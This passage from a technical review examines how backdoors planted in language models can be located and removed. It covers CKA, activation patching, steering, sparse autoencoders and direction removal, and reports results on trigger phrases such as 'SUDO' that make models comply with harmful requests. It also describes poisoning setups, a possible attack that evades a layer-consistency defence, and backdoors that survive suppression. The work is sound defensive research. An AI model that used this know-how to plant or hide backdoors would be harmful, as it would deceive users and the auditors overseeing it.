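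This success does not confirm that backdoors work by disrupting particular layers. At its strongest setting, the same training also reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts optimised to get past a model's refusals) on a clean Llama-2-7B from 63% to 29%. That model had no backdoor to remove, so the training may simply make models less sensitive to unusual inputs. The training also applies the same pressure to every layer, so it does not test whether the layers with the largest disruption matter most.

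An attacker who knows about the defence might train a backdoor that keeps neighbouring layers consistent. *CROW* acknowledges this possibility but does not test it.

### Predicting where fine-tuning will change a model

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, compared neighbouring layers with CKA before any poisoning took place. They wanted to predict which layers later training would change most. For each layer, they averaged its CKA with the two layers before it and the two after it, using the last token of ordinary prompts:

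$$\delta^{\ell} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}} \mathrm{CKA}\bigl(X^{(\ell)},X^{(\ell+j)}\bigr).$$

A low $\delta^\ell$ means the arrangement of the prompts changes quickly around layer ℓ. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the arrangement changed most between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset, and changed little after layer 15. This model had no planted backdoor, so an abrupt change between layers is not in itself a sign of tampering. The result also complicates *CROW*'s description of transitions in clean models as smooth, although *CROW* uses a different measure.

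Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned five chat models on each of five harmless datasets. To see which layers the training depended on, they restored the original weights in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much worse the model became at the new task. The layers with the lowest $\delta^\ell$ generally mattered most, with rank correlations between $\delta^\ell$ and the resulting loss ranging from −0.51 to −0.97. The correlation was much weaker for the original Llama-2-7B, which had no chat training, ranging from −0.31 to 0.15, so the rule may not hold for every model.

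They also measured canonical correlations between the top principal components of neighbouring layers. These correlations are the cosines of the principal angles in prompt space, so this is a rare direct comparison of CKA with a form of principal angles, though between layers rather than between clean and triggered prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average correlation with one component stayed near 1 at every layer. With three components it closely followed the CKA curve, and with ten it no longer resembled it. On another dataset, four components gave the best match. Anyone who computed the angles for only one value of *k* could easily have concluded that the two measures disagree.

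The backdoor experiment used three chat models and 107 harmful requests. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" to half the training examples and paired those with harmful answers, while the other half had safe answers. They trained each model for one epoch in three ways: with no layers frozen, with the five highest-$\delta^\ell$ layers frozen, and with the five lowest-$\delta^\ell$ layers frozen. They call the lowest-scoring layers critical. A further test on Phi-3 used the trigger "SUDO". The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as fully harmful.

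| Model and trigger | No layers frozen | Five highest-CKA layers frozen | Five lowest-CKA layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, phrase | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, phrase | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, phrase | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, "SUDO" | 67.7% | 46.7% | 16.3% |

Freezing the critical layers worked best every time. The paper's headline reduction of up to 40% seems to be in percentage points, relative to training with no layers frozen. Much of that reduction did not depend on choosing the right layers. Freezing the five highest-scoring layers, which Liu and colleagues describe as ineffective, achieved 41% to 72% of the same improvement. Using CKA to choose the layers added about 9 or 10 points to the reduction for the phrase and 30 for "SUDO".

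Some of this extra benefit may come from depth alone. The Llama-2-7B-Chat experiment largely compared freezing middle layers with freezing late ones, with no control that froze randomly chosen middle layers. The results also include no separate figure for harmful requests without the trigger, so freezing might have preserved the model's refusals in general instead of specifically preventing the backdoor.

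Freezing the critical layers as a defence may also slow the learning that a user wants. In a separate experiment with harmless data, training only the five critical layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the loss almost as quickly as training the whole model. The poisoned training lasted only one epoch, so it is unclear whether freezing prevents the backdoor or merely delays it.

These results concern where poisoned training is likely to change the weights, not where a trigger acts in the finished model. A frozen layer can still respond to a trigger that an earlier layer has learned to recognise, and a layer can change a great deal during fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Running clean and triggered prompts through the partly frozen models would show whether the response had moved to other layers or only weakened.

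## Whether the layers that change control the behaviour

A layer's hidden states can differ greatly between clean and triggered prompts without affecting what the model does. If a trigger shifts the hidden states of only some prompts, along a coordinate to which later layers give zero weight, CKA and the principal angles can change a lot while the output stays the same (ignoring the rescaling between layers). Shifting every prompt's hidden states by the same amount along a coordinate that later layers do use could change every output without affecting either measure. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output.

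### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Kulumba and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model on English text followed by the Latin trigger, which made it continue in French. They then replaced the vectors of the trigger's tokens with random noise, and it continued in English. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one original hidden state. (They call the triggered run "clean" because nothing in it is corrupted. Here "clean" always means without the trigger.)

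They scored each run by *D*, the average output score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, and measured the effect of a patch as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

The median of *D* was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a patch that raised *D* to 2.3 would have a recovery of 50%. This percentage depends on the corruption. When common English words replaced the trigger's tokens, the median fell to −2.4, and the same patched score would be a 59% recovery.

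Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the triggered one, tests whether the behaviour depends on the original state. The two tests can give different results when, for example, either of two attention heads can supply enough of the signal alone. Restoring either head then brings the behaviour back, but removing only one has no effect.

Ablation removes a component's output, usually by replacing it with zero or with its average over other prompts. Steering adds a vector, such as the trigger direction, to the hidden states of clean prompts to see whether the planted behaviour appears. Subtracting the vector from the hidden states of triggered prompts tests whether the behaviour stops.

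All these interventions can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. In six of ten test cases, noise made Gaperon write repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. If a behaviour disappears under such conditions, the intervention may have disrupted the model's output in general.

Lamparth and Reuel encountered this problem in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), one of the earliest attempts to locate a backdoor inside a language model. Their three-layer toy models learned to follow positive words with more positive words, but to switch to negative words after a trigger word. Replacing any one of the three MLPs with its average output removed the negative words. Replacing the first attention layer also removed them, but made the output incoherent. Activation patching was inconclusive because the inserted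 states seemed to disrupt the models too much.

Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the early MLPs, together with the initial token vectors, matter most to the backdoor. But when they froze the MLPs during poisoning, the models still learned a weaker backdoor, so the mechanism could also form elsewhere. Their test inputs were only two words long, so the models had little need for attention. Detecting a nine-token trigger requires attention heads, because MLPs cannot combine information from different positions.

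### How the Latin trigger travels through Gaperon

Kulumba and colleagues number Gaperon's 32 layers from 0 to 31. When they restored the hidden state at the last position, recovery was low in the first layers and rose along an S-shaped curve, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine trigger positions gave about 100% recovery from layer 0. The information is therefore present at the trigger's own positions from the start, and attention heads move it to the last position mainly in layers 3 to 7. The layers where the curve rises are more informative than the final layers, where high recovery is expected because the model computes the next word from the last position's final state alone.

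None of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 accounted for more than about 3% recovery, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were shuffled, every head's effect was close to zero. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each Latin word and then add the three results. Since a sum does not depend on order, this would explain why the trigger still works in most word orders.

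The starting layer depends on how the trigger is corrupted. Restoring the last position at layer 3 gave 1% recovery when noise replaced the trigger and 47% when English words did. Noise seems to prevent the heads in the next few layers from working normally. Kulumba and colleagues say the curve is steepest at layers 4 and 5 under both methods, but 47% recovery would put the halfway point close to layer 3.

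From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal remains at the last position and no MLP adds to it. Restoring a single MLP's output in these layers lowered recovery by 5% to 20%, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between one restored part and its corrupted surroundings. But corrupting the last position at any layer removed about 95% or more of the switch to French. This result was almost guaranteed in the final layers. It is more informative at layer 5, where the trigger's other positions were still intact and later heads could have read the trigger again but did not restore the signal.

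Layer 17 does not fit neatly into this account. Restoring its attention output gave 22% recovery, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, but follow-up tests did not confirm that the layer matters. Kulumba and colleagues also stopped the model from attending to the trigger's tokens in the late layers. This had no effect at first, but the switch weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. Some trigger information may therefore reach the last position well after layer 7.

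Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. Their evidence is indirect and comes from linear classifiers trained on ordinary French and English, which labelled the triggered text English. They also tried to compare the directions explicitly, estimating the French direction as the average difference between 30 English sentences and their French translations. The 30 differences pointed the same way only in layers 0 to 5, so layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden from the classifiers, had no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to. A safer claim is that the signal there does not resemble ordinary French.

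The MLP in layer 31 then turns the signal into French words. Restoring its output alone gave 62% recovery, about three times as much as restoring any other single component.

### What CKA and principal angles would probably show

The table below gives the expected profile for this circuit. It compares hidden states at the last position for the real trigger and a fake one that ends in the same token. All entries in the last three columns are inferred, not measured.

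| Layers | Stage | Expected CKA | Expected principal angles | Expected length of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The trigger is still at its own positions | Near 1 | Near 0° | Short |
| 3–7 | Heads add the signal to the last position | Near 1 if the signal is uniform, lower if it varies between prompts | Near 0° if uniform, otherwise one or a few large angles | Rises |
| 8–30 | The signal persists | Flat, or rising slowly | Flat, or shrinking | Roughly constant, but falling relative to the spread of the prompts |
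| 31 | The MLP produces French | Sharp drop | Several large angles | Rises sharply |

The entries for layers 3 to 7 depend on how similar the signal is across prompts. Lasnier and colleagues, who studied the same family of models, patched in each head's average output over all triggered prompts. Any effect therefore came from a vector that was the same for every prompt, and centring removes such a constant shift. If most of the signal is like this, CKA would stay near 1 while the model detects the trigger and fall only at layer 31, where the model prepares to output a French word that depends on the text. Someone using only the CKA curve would then place the backdoor more than 20 layers too late.

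Neither measure would show whether the signal resembles ordinary French, because neither uses ordinary French text for comparison. Testing this would require a third batch of text, in French, and would work only in the layers where French has a stable direction.

### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads through which the trigger acts and for the heads that normally set the output language. To find the first group, they inserted each head's average triggered output into runs with a fake trigger and measured how much more probable the correct French or German word became. To find the second, they inserted each head's average output on French or German text into runs on English text. They then compared the top ten heads from each ranking using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either.

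Across three model sizes and two languages, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random sets of ten heads would have an expected index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger works through existing language circuits instead of a separate circuit of its own. They also found that trigger information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through all three models, which is consistent with the early stage of the circuit in the 8-billion-parameter model.

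The overlap is better evidence for a shared output mechanism than for shared recognition. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three overlapping French heads that they single out are in layers 27 and 30. These layers are close to the output, where the model is about to write French in both cases. The heads are hard to reconcile with Kulumba and colleagues' finding that no component in layers 8 to 30 clearly adds to the signal. The two studies corrupted the input differently and used different scores, which may explain some of the disagreement.

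Ablating the shared heads made the models noticeably worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Heads that can push a model towards French when patched in are therefore not necessarily necessary for it to predict French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is almost a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it.

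### Features that detect the trigger without controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream within a layer of the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same tool to break hidden states into features.

They first looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of the training data. They ranked these features by F1, which reaches 1 only if a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then tested whether the best features controlled the language switch. For ablation, they rebuilt the hidden state without the chosen features, and counted the result only if the model still switched language at least half the time when the rebuild included all the features.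 For steering, they added a feature's direction to clean prompts.

At layer 15 of the larger model, the residual stream, attention and MLP all had features with an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. Steering with a residual-stream feature made the model continue clean English prompts in French 89% of the time, compared with at most 2% for attention and MLP features. In one run, ablating residual-stream features cut the share of French continuations on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. These are the best results from a search over many settings, so they overstate the typical effect, but Antoun and colleagues ran the same kind of search for each site.

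The circuit may explain this. By layer 15, the trigger signal is already in the residual stream at the last position, so the attention heads and the MLP can react to it without adding anything that later layers need. An auditor could use those reactions to detect the trigger, but editing them would not remove the backdoor.

The features at layer 31 tracked the output language instead. The best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on so much other text that its F1 was only 0.32. Steering with the top features produced French at most 3% of the time. The model switched to French on 71% of triggered prompts after a full rebuild of the hidden state, and on 77% after ablation. The output still depends entirely on layer 31's hidden state at the last position, but the autoencoder had not isolated the part that encodes the choice of language.

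At layer 15, ablation reduced the share of German continuations on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but steering with features from the same set of autoencoders produced no German. Antoun and colleagues attribute the failure of steering to the small amount of German in the training data. However, they also found that an autoencoder trained on text without any triggers had a feature that made the model write German 93% of the time, which counts against that explanation. The model could evidently be made to write German, so the other autoencoders may not have learned a separate feature for it.

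### Switching a backdoor on with one vector

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three kinds of backdoor in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and looked for the attention heads responsible. They averaged each head's output at the last token position over triggered prompts and inserted this average into runs on clean prompts. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the planted response, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero on triggered prompts.

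According to the paper's summary, ablating about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%, but this holds for only two of the six combinations. The table gives the attack success rate before and after ablating 32 heads.

| Planted behaviour | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Qwen2.5, before | Qwen2.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label for news stories | 100% | 9.7% | 91.9% | 30.7% |
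| Refusal of ordinary requests | 100% | 69.5% | 100% | 90.6% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% | 78.9% | 54.3% |

For the refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5, ablating 16 heads worked better than ablating 32, but the backdoor still had a success rate of 82.4%. The model may have other mechanisms for refusing, since it could already refuse before the poisoning.

Yu and colleagues add up the average outputs of the top 32 heads and call the result the backdoor vector. In Llama 2 with the compliance backdoor, adding this vector to the last position's hidden state at layer 5 raised the attack success rate on clean prompts from 0% to 85.2%. Subtracting it at layer 16 on triggered prompts lowered the rate from 75.8% to 0.4%. Vectors built from random heads had little effect, with rates of 6.7% after adding and 71.4% after subtracting. The same backdoor was harder to control in Qwen2.5,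 where the rate was 26.6% after adding the backdoor vector and 55.9% after subtracting it. All these figures come from the layer that worked best in each case.

A single vector can also produce the effect of many backdoors in image models. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* tests the trigger direction of a single layer in 33 models with 12 blocks each. Adding this direction to the activations of clean images at every position of a chosen layer made the models assign 93.7% of the images to the attacker's class. Adding only the part for the class token, the position from which the model makes its final decision, did so for 67.6%.

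Steering the class token generally has little effect in the early layers, then starts to work over a span of two or three layers that depends on the attack. For SSBA, whose trigger is a faint pattern that varies from picture to picture, this happened around layers 5 and 6, and the effect changed from layer to layer in much the same way across three datasets. Faint, widespread triggers tended to reach the class token in earlier layers than visible patches did. The paper's explanation is that a model can detect a faint disturbance in each part of the picture separately, whereas recognising a patch or a fixed pattern depends on position.

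Steering all positions, by contrast, already works in the earliest layers for fixed triggers such as a patch. But adding the average difference at every position in the first layer is almost the same as pasting the trigger onto the image, so this success does not show that the first layer detects the trigger. Steering the class token gives better evidence of when the trigger's effect reaches the part of the network that determines the output.

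A further experiment removed the trigger direction *r*, scaled to length 1, from the weights. It replaced each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - rr^\top W.$$

After the edit, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is strong evidence that the backdoors depend on the direction. It does not show which layer matters, because the edit applies to every layer.

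### What remains after removing a direction

An attack success rate of zero does not mean that the backdoor has gone. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, poisoned LoRA adapters so that a trigger made the model recommend a malicious command. An adapter adds a correction proportional to *BA* to each weight matrix, where *A* and *B* are two narrow matrices. For each of the 168 corrections in their main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they recorded how suffixes that included the trigger changed the correction's output. They then took the main direction *u* of these changes and removed it from *B*:

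$$B' = (I - uu^\top)B.$$

On 12 requests, each with 20 different suffixes, the attack success rate fell from 60.4% to 0%, but 58.3% of the trigger's effect on the outputs remained, measured by its norm. Fu and Gao then merged the edited adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. The attack success rate was 100% after one pass through them. A model that had never been poisoned was still at 0% after the first pass and reached 100% after the second.

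Repeating the removal, now on both *A* and *B*, gradually took away this head start:

| Rounds of removal | Trigger's effect remaining | ASR after one pass | ASR after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0% | 100% |

With only 12 test prompts, 8.3% is a single prompt. More rounds also shrink the whole adapter, so Fu and Gao checked whether size alone could explain the trend. Randomly rotating the poisoned matrices kept their size but destroyed their alignment with the trigger's effect, and the head start vanished. Adding random noise made the adapter larger but left the head start intact. The head start therefore depended on the remaining response to the trigger.

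The direction they removed was not specific to the trigger, however. Polite phrases such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction, and removing it also brought the attack success rate to zero. The adapter works in only eight dimensions, so almost any change to the prompt pushes its output along its strongest direction. The same edit to an unpoisoned adapter trained to give short replies lengthened its replies from an average of 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the original model's 141. Someone comparing the subspaces of clean and triggered prompts inside such an adapter could easily mistake this shared direction for the backdoor.

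Removing one direction was also not always enough. In Spark-X2.6-4B, the edit lowered the attack success rate only from 17.5% to 16.2%, apparently because the backdoor used all eight dimensions. When the trigger was a sentence style instead of a phrase, removing one direction left a success rate of 54.2%, and removing six brought it to zero.

Fu and Gao also compared groups of layers, keeping the total size of the edit the same:

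| Layers edited (of 24) | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| 0–7 | 70.8% |
| 8–15 | 66.7% |
| 16–23 | 12.5% |
| All | 19.6% |

Editing only early or middle layers raised the share of clean prompts that set off the backdoor from 8.3% to as much as 66.7%. If this model recognises the trigger early, as Gaperon does, the layers that recognise it are a poor place to make this kind of repair. One possible reason is that the adapter's later layers remain intact and can still produce the planted response from a disturbed input.

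### Where similarity and interventions agree and clash

No published study seems to have run CKA or principal angles alongside interventions on the same backdoor, so this comparison relies on related measures. Representation measures and interventions agree best on where the trigger's effect begins. In Llama-2-7B-chat, Li and colleagues found that triggered harmful requests had moved towards harmless ones by layer 11, but not at layer 1. In the same model with a similar backdoor, Yu and colleagues could induce the behaviour most effectively in layers 3 and 5. Both results suggest that the effect begins in the first third of the network, but Li and colleagues measured too few layers to compare the results more closely.

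The most serious conflict concerns uniform shifts, which centring removes. Yu and colleagues added the same backdoor vector to every prompt at layer 5, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 85.2%. Yet CKA between the hidden states before and after this change would be exactly 1 at that layer, and every principal angle would be 0°. The steering experiments on image models used the average difference between triggered and clean pictures, which centring also removes. A real trigger may act less uniformly than these artificial shifts, but both measures still ignore the part of its effect that researchers have found easiest to use as a switch.

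In late layers, the trigger is easy to detect, but the behaviour is harder to control with a fixed vector. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers that recognised triggered prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards, yet their backdoor vector had almost no effect after layer 27. This doesn't rule out a role for the last layers, because copying the whole hidden state at the last position would still carry the behaviour over, as it did in Gaperon. Whether a layer appears to control the behaviour therefore depends on what the experimenter inserts there. The vector comes from the outputs of selected heads, many of them in earlier layers, and the signal may have to take another form to work in the last layers.

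Measuring each component's output separately also does not show whether that component controls the behaviour. A drop in CKA at the attention output of layer 15 would suggest that the heads in that layer respond to the trigger. In Gaperon they do respond, but ablating the features that respond best changes nothing. Liu and colleagues weakened a backdoor most by freezing layers chosen with CKA, which gives some support for using CKA to choose layers. However, their experiment concerned where training plants a backdoor, not which hidden states the finished model relies on.

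In Fu and Gao's results, a measure of difference was a better warning sign than the model's behaviour. After one round of removal, the adapter would have appeared repaired in an ordinary test, although the trigger still had a large effect on its outputs.
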